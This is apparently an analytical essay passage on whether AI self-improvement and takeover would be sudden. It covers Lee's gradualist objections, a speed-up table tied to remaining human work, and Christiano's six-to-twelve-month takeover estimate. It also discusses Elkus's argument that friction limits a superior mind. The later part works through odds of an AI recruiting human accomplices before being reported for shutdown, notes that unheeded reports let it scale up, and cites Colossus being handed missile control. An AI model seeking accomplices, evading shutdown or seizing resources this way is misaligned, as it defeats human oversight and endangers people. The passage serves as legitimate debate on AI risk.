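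Lee objects to the scenario because it has a single turning point and a single villain, not because it sounds like science fiction, as self-driving cars once did. He points out that AI was already helping to build AI in 2024, yet Meta credited 736 people for its Llama 3.1 models, up from about 170 for Llama 2. He expected AI to write 80 or 90% of the code within a few years, without any clear moment when it took over. He also expected companies to sell access to many copies of their best models, so anyone threatened by one AI could ask another for help.

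The first forecast has held up well. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that in May Anthropic said Claude wrote 80% of its merged code. METR, which evaluates AI systems, later estimated that Anthropic's models had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. The change is large, but it wasn't sudden.

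The best reply, from a reader's comment under Lee's article, is that AI's self-improvement becomes the main force only when the last human bottlenecks disappear. If people still do a share *h* of the work of building a new model, and AI does the rest almost instantly, the whole job takes about *h* times as long as before, so it goes about 1/*h* times as fast.

| Share of the work left to people | Greatest possible speed-up |
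|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 20% | 5 times |
| 5% | 20 times |
| 1% | 100 times |

Going from 50% to 20% adds much less speed than going from 5% to 1%. So even if AI takes over the work gradually, as Lee expects, progress could still accelerate sharply near the end. In practice, computing power would also limit the pace.

Lee's side can answer that the last share may never disappear. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in September 2026 that people can hand a task to AI once it is clear enough to specify, but will keep the vague and essential work in between. He points to software companies that still need engineers and release products only moderately faster, even though AI writes nearly all their code.

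Some people who expect superhuman AI don't think it has to arrive suddenly either. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *My AI Opinions* estimates how long it might take to get from roughly human-level AI to AI that could produce a century of technology in a year, giving a 25% chance of less than two years and a 25% chance of more than fifty. Others are much more alarmed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that the safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months.

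Lee's point about many copies now looks weaker. *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026) describes a few organisations, the companies that build the leading models, running thousands of AI agents at once to improve their own work. There are many agents, as Lee expected, but not everyone has equal access to them. Lambert still finds the leap from these developments to extinction "very religious".

The charge of writing science fiction now comes from people with a stake in whether it is true. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Richard Socher’s startup is teaching AI to build itself*, quotes the head of a $4.65 billion company complaining of "sci-fi scenarios that are sometimes now disguised as research". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic and worries about the risks himself, makes the milder complaint that some warnings in 2023 and 2024 sounded so much like religion or science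 fiction that they provoked a backlash.

Muehlhauser and Lee also disagree about which outcome needs more things to happen. Muehlhauser thinks people overestimate the chance of a happy ending because it requires several things to go right together, and underestimate the chance of disaster because it could come about in many ways. Three independent steps that each have an 80% chance will all succeed only 51% of the time, while five independent routes to disaster, each with a 10% chance, give a 41% chance that at least one happens. But Lee describes disaster as requiring a long chain of steps, including a sudden leap in ability, one dominant system and people who fail to stop it. If he is right, multiplying the probabilities makes disaster less likely. Whether either scenario would make a good film doesn't settle the disagreement.

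### Intelligence and power

In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (2023), an essay in *The New Atlantis*, Adam Elkus doubts that a superior mind would get its way even if somebody built one. He uses the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's idea of friction, which is that plans go wrong because information is false, equipment breaks and people don't cooperate. Vladimir Putin controlled a large army and a secret service when he invaded Ukraine in 2022, but he depended on subordinates who told him what he wanted to hear. An AI without a body would depend on people even more.

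People also cheat machines. Elkus recalls that Uber and Lyft drivers together tricked the companies' software into raising fares, and that much of the internet's traffic is fake users clicking on fake content. A machine that learned about humanity from such data would learn many false things.

Suppose a machine needs an accomplice and writes to strangers. Out of every 100, one agrees to help, four report it to somebody who can shut it down, and the rest ignore the message. Writing to more strangers doesn't improve the odds, because the first person who doesn't ignore the message is still four times as likely to report the machine as to help it. The machine has a one in five chance of finding one accomplice before anyone reports it, and a one in 125 chance of finding three. If nobody acts on the reports, however, it can find more accomplices just by writing to more people. Email fraudsters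 stay in business that way, and Elkus himself quotes Ord's observation that criminals already steal and blackmail entirely over the internet.

Elkus admits that his objections don't refute the disaster scenarios. He calls stories in which humanity unites to beat the machines "sentimental fluff" and suggests a black comedy instead. In it, a would-be Skynet simulates its conquest, finds people too dishonest and unpredictable to control, and gives up, much as WOPR does in *WarGames*. But this is also a defeat plot. It replaces love and intuition with human awfulness and still assumes that the machine can't cope with what makes us special.

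The best reply is that power doesn't have to come from persuading people. skluug recounts that when Christiano described AI systems seeking influence, a journalist took him to mean influence over people's minds, and Christiano explained that he also meant control of resources, including the military. In *Colossus*, the computer didn't have to trick anyone into giving it the missiles, because the president had given it control of them before the trouble started. Practical obstacles also slow the people resisting the AI. Forbin's team needed three years and the cooperation of two governments to replace the missiles' triggers without being noticed, while Colossus could fire a missile at once.
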